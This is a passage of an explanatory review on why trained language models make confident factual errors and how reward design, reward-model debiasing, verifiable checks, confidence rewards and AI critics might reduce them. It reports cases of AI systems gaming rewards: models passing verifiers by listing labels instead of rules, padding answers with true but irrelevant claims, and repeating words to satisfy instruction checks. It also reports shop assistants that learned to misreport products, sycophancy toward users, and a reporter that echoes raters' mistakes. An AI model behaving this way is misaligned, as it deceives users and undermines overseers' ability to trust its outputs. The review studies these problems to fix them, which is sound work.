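Less artificial training may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared twelve models on three benchmarks and reports that reinforcement learning on final outcomes tends to increase false statements in a model's reasoning. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to rewards based only on the final answer, which give little guidance on the steps. When they penalized unsupported steps, models hallucinated less without becoming less accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025)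 suggests a more mundane explanation, that this kind of training concentrates on maths and code and neglects other facts.

The leading models still make many factual errors when they can't look things up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests recall in many fields. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, which together with its score implies that it got about 22% of questions wrong and declined about 10%. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining more than two thirds of the time.

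Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a net score of 0.57 on the public part of the same test for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so the net score hardly changed. On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, this would count as progress. The change looks like the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe, but Anthropic still pays crowd workers to choose between answers, so we can't tell from the figures which part of the training is responsible.

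OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged one. If Sol made some of the original errors, the comparison favours Astra, because the sample would include Sol's known failures and not Astra's. The test shows that users notice and report some falsehoods, which developers can then correct. It leaves out conversations in which nobody noticed an error, which matter most for the claim that ratings reward plausibility over truth.

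### Telling the explanations apart

Commercial models go through every kind of training, so their final error rates can't separate the causes. A better test would put the same questions to saved copies of one model, called checkpoints, from before and after each stage. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Main cause | When confident errors should appear | Where they should be most common |
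|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Already present in the base model | Facts that are rare in the training text |
| Human ratings | Increase during preference training | Questions on which raters miss the error |
| All-or-nothing marking | Increase during training with verifiable rewards | Questions the model is unsure about, even if raters could check them |

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) takes a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries written by the final model and measures how strongly each earlier checkpoint favours one kind over the other. Because the texts stay the same, a change in the scores can't come from a change in what the model writes. Researchers could use the same method with true and false answers to factual questions.

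The fine-tuning examples behind a checkpoint may come from models already trained on ratings, a problem Yang and colleagues ran into with sycophancy. Researchers could avoid this by fine-tuning a model on examples written by people. They could then train one copy of it on human ratings, another on an answer key, and a third on an answer key with a penalty for errors. If only the first became more confidently wrong, the ratings would be the cause. If the first two did and the third didn't, the cause would be a marking scheme that doesn't penalize errors.

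Researchers should also show new raters the wrong answers from each copy of the model. All-or-nothing marking can explain why a model guesses, but not why its wrong guesses would become harder to spot, because an answer key gives every wrong answer the same mark, however persuasive it is. If wrong guesses became harder to spot only in the copy trained on ratings, that would be hard to explain without the ratings.

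## Can the known biases be removed from the reward?

Raters tend to favour confident wording and longer answers, and optimization can turn a modest preference into a model's usual behaviour. Developers already know many of the cues that sway raters, and could try to correct for them in the reward model, which is cheaper than collecting the ratings again.

### What reward models still favour

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them recent and at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. For questions with known answers, they wrote correct and wrong answers both plainly and after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A sensible reward model would rank the plain correct answer first, then the hedged correct one, the hedged wrong one, and the plain wrong one. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above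 hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The Mercury answer would be at the same disadvantage because it says "probably".

The length results show that trying to fix a bias can create the opposite one. For each maths problem, the researchers paired a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, and then with the same correct answer padded to nearly 480 words. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but favoured the correct answer once it was padded. The newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalized padding so much that they more often chose the short wrong answer.

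All five reward models also favoured agreement with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model got right if the user expressed no opinion, the model preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy of one of the same reward models, which led the leaderboard. The model gave higher scores to answers with invented supporting details or a made-up quotation from a named official, while an AI judge preferred the answers without them.

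### Subtracting a measured feature

The simplest correction is to measure a feature and charge for it:

corrected reward = learned reward − penalty × length

A more careful version fits a curve showing how the reward varies with length across many answers, then subtracts the part that length predicts. This assumes that longer answers aren't really better. In the planet example the correct answer is the longer one, so penalizing length would put the wrong answer, Venus, further ahead.

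Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared these corrections with one of their own on RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models can ignore style. In its easy pairs the better answer is also the more elaborately presented one, and in its hard pairs it is the plainer one. These are the percentages of pairs that one reward model, FsfairX, judged correctly:

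| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Fitted length curve | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Editing neurons | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The fitted curve replaced a strong preference for elaborate answers with a preference about half as strong for plain ones. Overall accuracy did not change, although the results on the hard pairs alone would have looked like a great success.

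### Editing the reward model's internals

Fein and colleagues instead remove a cue from the reward model's internal activity, the list of numbers it computes just before producing a score. To remove hedging, they take many pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge, average the activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for hedging. For any new answer with activity h, they then compute

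h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

and let the reward model score h′ instead. The product p · h measures how far the activity points in the hedging direction, and α = 1 removes that component completely.

This reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five reward models and left average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%. Afterwards, the reward models still tended to favour the plain version when they could identify the right answer, and favoured the hedged version when they couldn't.

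The effect of a related edit, which removes the directions associated with confidence, depended on the reward model and on how much was removed. The researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. For one reward model, removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much reduced it to 0.01. For another, full removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13. Some of the activity associated with confidence evidently carried information about correctness.

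The method didn't work for sycophancy. Removing the direction for agreement made the reward models less likely to side with mistaken users, but it also made them less likely to side with users who were right, or made them worse in other ways.

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons in the reward model. They find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks or bold type, and hold each of them, under 2% of the total, at its median value. In their example, the reward model FsfairX scored a long, nicely formatted explanation of autumn leaves that invented an "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a short, correct one, but after the edit the correct one scored higher.

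The researchers also tested whether the edit makes language models more truthful. They labeled comparisons using reward models with and without the edit, trained a language model on each set of labels by direct preference optimization, and tested both models on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. With the edit, scores rose by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3 points in three of the four settings and fell by 0.3 in the other. The paper reports no margin of error, and differences this small could easily be noise. The five features don't include confidence or invented detail, so perhaps a large gain was never likely.

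The newest method, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), changes only the final weights that turn a reward model's internal activity into a score. It prepares an edit for each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and applies the edits that matter most to the scores of a new set of answers. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 18 percentage points on three tests of bias. One of those tests consists of RM-Bench's hard pairs, on which a correction can do well by overshooting, so Liu and colleagues limit how much each edit may reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons. They also used an edited reward model to select answers and to train two language models. An AI judge found less padding and sycophancy in the results and about the same quality. This is more encouraging than the benchmark scores, though the judge's quality ratings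 don't measure how many answers were correct.

### Penalizing agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. When the user's belief is false, the corrected reward is

learned reward − λ × A

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. By their Theorem 6, the right penalty for a given question is

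λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the rest. If the correcting answers already have the higher average, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Otherwise the penalty keeps agreement exactly as common as before training. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one that uncorrected training would produce. Suppose the user thinks the closest planet is Venus, and the reward for that answer is 0.41 higher than for the correction. Then λ is 0.41 whatever the value of β, and the model still answers Venus 30% of the time.

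The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce what was already there. It also depends on a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often imply their beliefs without stating them, that neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

The developer also has to know that the user's belief is false. This is feasible for training questions built around known misconceptions, but much harder for questions nobody has checked. Penalizing all agreement would hurt users who are right, as removing the agreement direction did.

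Computing λ separately for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single value for all questions that contain false beliefs. This would hold agreement steady only on average. Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of training.

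### What a length penalty did to accuracy

Removing one cue from the reward doesn't remove the pressure to score highly. Lamparth and colleagues argue that training may then exploit another cue instead, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against the leaderboard-topping reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of an answer. They ran each version four times and report the averages:

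| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But under the stronger penalty, the model became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

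This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only four points, and it isn't obvious why a model that hedges less should also get fewer trivia questions right. Accuracy must have varied a lot across the four runs with the stronger penalty, since its 95% interval is 29% to 52%. The researchers didn't directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. They also didn't check whether the model had started refusing questions, though they think this is unlikely. They used only one reward model and one language model. So the experiment shows that a length penalty can do unexpected damage, but the reason is less certain.

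The column without a penalty counts against a simple form of the claim that training on ratings rewards plausibility over truth. This reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, yet optimizing for it did not change the trained model's confidence or accuracy. The trained model also did not abandon right answers more often when a user objected. However, the run lasted only 600 steps, and the starting model had already been through its developer's instruction training, so it may have changed before this run.

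In earlier work cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three other language models, using a different reward model. GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the answers less often late in training, but here the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao, Zhang and colleagues showed these refusals only with examples, and didn't measure whether the models refused more than they would have without the penalty.

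### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer. But the model being trained produces new answers, and the side effects of training depend on which features occur together in those answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a simplified case. Suppose that answers vary in length, confidence and correctness, that the learned reward is the sum of all three, and that only correctness matters. The developer removes length from the reward. Compared with training on the original reward, this changes the trained model's answers by

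change in confidence = −β × correlation of length with confidence

change in correctness = −β × correlation of length with correctness

where both correlations are across the starting model's answers. The proof uses four starting models:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Effect of removing length from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | More correct, equally confident |
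| 0.5 | −0.5 | More correct, less confident |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Less correct, less confident |
| 0 | 0.5 | Less correct, equally confident |

The test answers, the reward and the correction are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them is the same too. Even knowing exactly how correct each test answer is wouldn't help. If a model's longer answers hedge more, length correlates negatively with confidence, and the correction makes the model more confident, as in the experiment.

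The proof assumes perfect optimization, a reward that adds up the features, and features that follow bell curves. It shows that a fixed test can miss the problem, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the test answers come from a different source than the model being trained. If they come from that model, a developer who knows β can weight each answer by e^(β × reward) to estimate the result of training in advance. The estimate is unreliable when optimization favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

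Two published corrections show that the problem isn't only theoretical. Lamparth and colleagues applied the fitted length curve and the method from *One Bias After Another* to five reward models, which each then picked the best of 64 answers. Across all questions together, the curve cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same question, and within questions the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, the share of correct maths answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing a direction did better, improving the chosen answers on general requests for four of the five reward models and making them worse for the other. (Fein and Lamparth helped write both papers, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's.)

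The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests. Another twelve reported better results after optimization but didn't adequately track which other features changed. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a trained model. None measured how confident the trained model was. Many of these corrections may work well, but the published evidence doesn't show that they do.

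### How to test a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend judging a correction by the answers it leads to. A developer should use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, then measure whether the answers improved and how their length, confidence and sycophancy changed. The measure of improvement has to be independent of the reward, and one measure may not be enough. In their own experiment, the length penalty would have looked harmless if judged by multiple-choice accuracy alone.

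They also advise testing each correction on at least two starting models from different families, and reporting how widely the reward scores vary before and after it. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as halving β. A correction could therefore seem to reduce a bias when it had only weakened the optimization.

If the answers get worse, the developer should try removing only part of the cue. If some partial correction works better than no correction, the full one went too far. If no partial correction does, the cue probably carried real information about quality. The researchers say that even when every test goes well, developers should claim only that the bias didn't move to any of the features they measured.

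## Can answers be checked against something other than a rater's judgement?

Correcting a reward model can remove particular cues, but the reward is still based on what raters thought of an answer. Developers can also base a reward on an automatic check, published sources, how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, or what happened to someone who took its advice.

### Known answers, tests and proofs

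A verifiable reward is usually 1 if an answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. If the check is exact, sounding convincing earns no extra reward. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* compared two rewards for training a model on school maths problems, keeping the method and data the same. Rewarding answers that an AI judge accepted raised the judge's acceptance rate by 14 percentage points but left accuracy flat. Rewarding answers that matched the known solution raised accuracy by 3 points and barely changed the judge's acceptance rate.

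Automatic checkers sometimes reject right answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these mistakes. Programs that compare maths answers with a key hardly ever accept a wrong answer, but in one study they rejected 7 to 14% of right ones, and 42 to 65% on general science. (A simple checker may not recognize that 0.5 is the same as 1/2.) Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular software repair benchmark, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

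Random mistakes do surprisingly little harm, just as they do when raters make them. If a checker accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, then

reward gap between right and wrong answers = 1 − m − f

Reversing the verdict on 40% of questions shrinks the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.2, but right answers still score higher. In a study that did this, training raised a model's score on a maths test from 4.8% to 72.0%. Without the reversals, the score rose to 75.9%.

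A checker's mistakes are much worse when a model can learn to trigger them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker for some arithmetic tasks also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", much as a rater may accept a wrong answer written in a confident tone. Accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

It is less clear how much damage ordinary weak tests do. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write short Python programs, rewarding one copy of each model for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and another for passing about a hundred newer ones. In the main experiment, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and close to half of the programs they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Yet the two copies' scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. The wrongly rewarded programs didn't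 become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program.

Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer training could give a different result. Wen and colleagues asked people to judge the programs when they used a two-test reward, but Zhang didn't, so the bugs in Zhang's programs may still have become harder to spot. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports clearer damage in a model with 4 billion parameters, which was trained against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. With one of the weak checkers, the true reward was lower in every repeat than with the exact checker, though the difference wasn't always significant.

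A model can also pass a check without doing the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for the rule that separated them, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A checker that tests only whether each train gets the right label will also accept a list of the trains and their directions, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". Models trained on verifiable rewards, including OpenAI's GPT-5, sometimes produced such lists. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting and 84 at its highest. The models without this training produced none.

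Finished models differ in many ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, each with a different checker. One checker tested only the labels, and the copy trained with it increasingly earned its reward with answers that weren't real rules. The other checker renamed the trains before applying the rule, so a list of train names wouldn't work. The copy trained with that checker kept finding real rules.

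Proof checkers provide the strictest check, but they confirm only that a proof establishes its formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched about 10,000 problem statements written for the proof checker Lean, many of them different versions of the same problem. They flagged 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them by machine. Some statements subtracted natural numbers, for which Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Others contained contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, so a model could earn the reward without solving the intended problem. At least three proofs from one AI prover relied on a bug in Lean, which its developers have since fixed.

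A developer can't find a checker's errors by watching the reward rise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes limits on what developers can learn about these errors from the checker's verdicts, and uses separate audits of some answers to correct the training.

Most answers can't be checked without a rater's judgement. *ProfBench* (2025) lists the usual exceptions: competition maths, programs with tests, science questions with a single short answer, and instructions such as using a word five times. Advice about a settlement offer can be good in many ways, and no answer key could list them all. For open-ended questions like this, *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) shows the model two answers and rewards it for choosing the better one. The choice is easy to check, but only because a person or another model has already decided which answer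 is better.

### Checking claims against sources

A long answer can mix true and false claims. To compute a factuality reward, an AI model splits the answer into separate claims, retrieves pages about each one, and judges whether the pages support it. If the pages support S of the T claims, the simplest score is the precision, S/T.

The Venus answer makes roughly three claims: that Venus is the closest planet on average, that its orbit is next to Earth's, and that it passes within about 40 million kilometres of us. Good sources support only the last two, so the answer's precision is 2/3, while they support every claim in the Mercury answer. But if the retrieved pages repeat the common mistake that Venus is closest on average, the Venus answer gets full marks and the Mercury answer loses some.

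A model can raise its precision by leaving out every claim that might be wrong. Among the five methods compared in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the one with the highest precision on biographies had learned to write a single very short sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average. Developers therefore reward detail as well. A common score combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target K:

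score = 2 × P × R / (P + R), where P = S/T and R = min(1, S/K)

With K = 20, an answer with ten claims, all true, scores 0.67, and so does an answer with forty claims, half of them false. Whoever sets K decides how many false claims to accept in order to get more true ones, and that decision can't be checked against a source.

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* combines S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, with an optional bonus for more supported claims and an AI judge's score for relevance. Even without the bonus, the first term is 0.91 for ten true claims and 0.5 for one. In the comparison, 36% of the biographies written by a model trained on this reward contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The researchers call this reward hacking. However, the share was between 36%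 and 46% for all the methods that produced long answers, so this reward did not clearly cause more padding. After the researchers discounted irrelevant claims, the model's score on biographies was slightly higher than the starting model's (0.342 compared with 0.325).

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with omissions by also rewarding the model for covering a checklist of relevant facts. The model therefore loses reward if it skips the difficult part of a question. But the reward is for facts that the starting model already knew, so it does little to encourage the model to include others.

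The results depend heavily on the choice of sources. In the comparison, checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of a web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. A true claim counts as false if the search finds no support for it. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A reward with this pattern of errors would discourage true claims that are hard to look up, along with false ones.

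### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also earn reward for knowing how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer and computed

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward when right | Reward when wrong | Average |
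|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A model that is right with probability p and states a confidence of q receives an average reward of p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q equals p. The average reward is then p², so the model does best by also choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every rule for scoring confidence has this second property. If the penalty were the logarithmic score often used for forecasts, a model that was right 60% of the time and stated 60% confidence would get an average reward of about −0.07. It could get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

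Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the information needed for the answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for being correct. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, smaller than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still large. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, rewarding calibration gives the right incentive but doesn't guarantee that a model will be calibrated in use.

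The method also works only if the correct answers are known. If a rater's approval replaced the answer key, the model would do best to state the probability of approval as its confidence. If 60% of raters approved its answer about Venus, it would learn to state 60% confidence in that answer.

Other rewards encourage a model to decline when it is unsure. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. As under a 50% threshold in Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme, guessing then pays only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. These are the average results on four sets of questions for a model with 8 billion parameters that could consult retrieved documents:

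| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Right or wrong only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Credit for declining | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Giving the model credit for declining to answer led to 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, and 8 fewer right ones, than a reward that counted only right and wrong answers. That is worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not for a pub quiz. The RLHF version did slightly better than the starting model here, but without documents its right answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7% and its wrong ones rose from 53.1% to 57.8%.

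Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, vary the credit a model gets for declining to answer, depending on how its other attempts at the same question turned out. This beat a fixed credit on only 17 of 31 datasets. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, measure confidence without an answer key. Their model answers each question ten times and earns a reward for saying "sure" when at least half of its answers agree with the one it gave, or "unsure" when fewer do. On its own, this would fully reward a model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times and said "sure". To address this, An and Xu also reward correct answers, which requires an answer key.

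### Rating after the consequences are known

The AI shop assistants that Liang and colleagues tested learned to misreport products because customers gave their ratings before finding out what they had bought. The researchers' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. An AI model then simulates the outcome, for instance that the new television lacks the resolution the customer wanted. The customer chooses between two assistants only after learning the outcome.

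An assistant can persuade a customer that a purchase will go well, but it can't influence a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what it said. Liang and colleagues argue that the method therefore works even if the simulation is inaccurate. Their argument holds for deception, but a model trained with an inaccurate simulation could still learn to give advice that works only in that simulation. Their simulated shop avoided this problem because the outcome depended on a list of product features.

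In their human study, another 100 people used an assistant trained with hindsight:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The first row matters most for the claim about plausibility, because customers rated the two assistants almost equally even though one was costing them money and the other was helping. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, so the exact figures may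 not apply to other purchases.

The benefit seemed to extend beyond shopping. On a hallucination benchmark, the starting model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the hindsight version scored 0.50.

Real outcomes often arrive too late to be useful. A patient may not know for years whether a treatment was the right choice, and by then the developer will have replaced the model. Other outcomes never arrive. In the human study, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they would not have blamed an assistant that wrongly told them no product was suitable. Someone who accepts a settlement never finds out what a court would have awarded. A simulator can estimate what would have happened in these cases, but nobody can check whether the estimate is right.

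### What each design can cover

Three of the questions used earlier show how far each design reaches:

| Reward | Which planet is closest? | Should I accept this settlement? | What caused the war? | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Yes | No | No | What to test, and what counts as correct |
| Support from sources | Yes, if the sources are right | Facts and law, but not the decision | Dates and events, but not their importance | Which sources to trust, and how much detail to reward |
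| Calibration or declining | Yes | Only for predictions that someone later checks | No | The answer key, and how bad an error is |
| Rating after the outcome | Rarely, since little depends on it | Partly, if the outcome becomes known | No | Whether things turned out well, and what would have happened otherwise |

Some developers add human preferences back alongside automatic checks. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that researchers found models could pass checks on instructions without doing what the user wanted. For example, a model asked to use a word five times can simply repeat it at the end of its response. Earlier projects responded by supplementing the automatic check with a reward model trained on preferences or an AI judge of the user's intent.

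Moving human judgement to an earlier stage can still make it more reliable. A person writing a test or choosing sources can spend days on it and ask colleagues to look for mistakes, while a rater has minutes. But a mistake in a test affects every answer the test scores. Formal proofs are the best case because they leave so little for people to read. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how an AI assistant helped write Lean code for results in control engineering. Lean checked every step of the proofs, and the researchers read the formal statements to make sure they matched the original results.

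## Can raters be helped to judge what they cannot check?

When an answer can't be checked automatically, a rater has to judge it. Another AI model could help by pointing out errors or arguing the other side, but then the rater has to decide whether to believe that model.

### The human simulator

Christiano and colleagues explain the basic difficulty with an imaginary vault protecting a diamond. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people like best. That sequence might stop a thief, or it might put a fake diamond in front of the camera. To predict footage of a fake, the model has to represent the swap somehow. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and indicate whether the real diamond is still there.

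People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. It might become a "direct translator", which puts what the model represents into ordinary language, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Both score the same if the people supplying the answers are always right, but if those people ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. When a swap is too clever for anyone to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

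Ratings create the same problem. A model that says what raters would believe is rated as highly as a truthful one on questions they get right, and higher on questions they get wrong, like the one about Venus.

Helping people understand more is the obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that developers can build honest AI assistants for this purpose, and then look for a way it could still fail. Training might find useful patterns with far fewer resources than any assistant would need to explain them. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. A reporter could then simulate a person with the best assistance developers can practically provide and still miss a swap that relied on something nobody had explained.

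This is a worst-case argument, since Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails. It doesn't show that helping raters is useless for today's models.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to rule out the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance in response to changes in the model's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describes that situation. Its answers vary more without becoming more truthful.

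### AI critics

A critic model reads an answer and lists its errors for the rater. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained mostly on Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, recorded them, and ranked several critiques of each altered program. The developers then trained the critic on these rankings by RLHF. Although this training also relied on human ratings, the contractors knew about at least one real bug in each altered program and could see which critiques had found it. When the researchers left out the altered programs, raters agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

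CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, another person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time.

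The comparison is encouraging, but the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean a quarter of all "flawless" answers were bad. Nobody checked the reviewers' verdicts against a known answer either, so some reviewers may have accepted a convincing but mistaken critique.

CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did, and its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. When contractors edited its drafts, the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on ratings made with this help, so they couldn't say whether the model would have improved. They warn that critics may also introduce consistent biases, which would be worse than random false alarms because training could amplify the biases.

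With a critic, the rater mainly has to decide whether a specific complaint is correct. This is usually easier than searching the whole answer for errors, especially if the critic quotes the faulty line. If the critic finds nothing, the rater still has to judge the answer itself.

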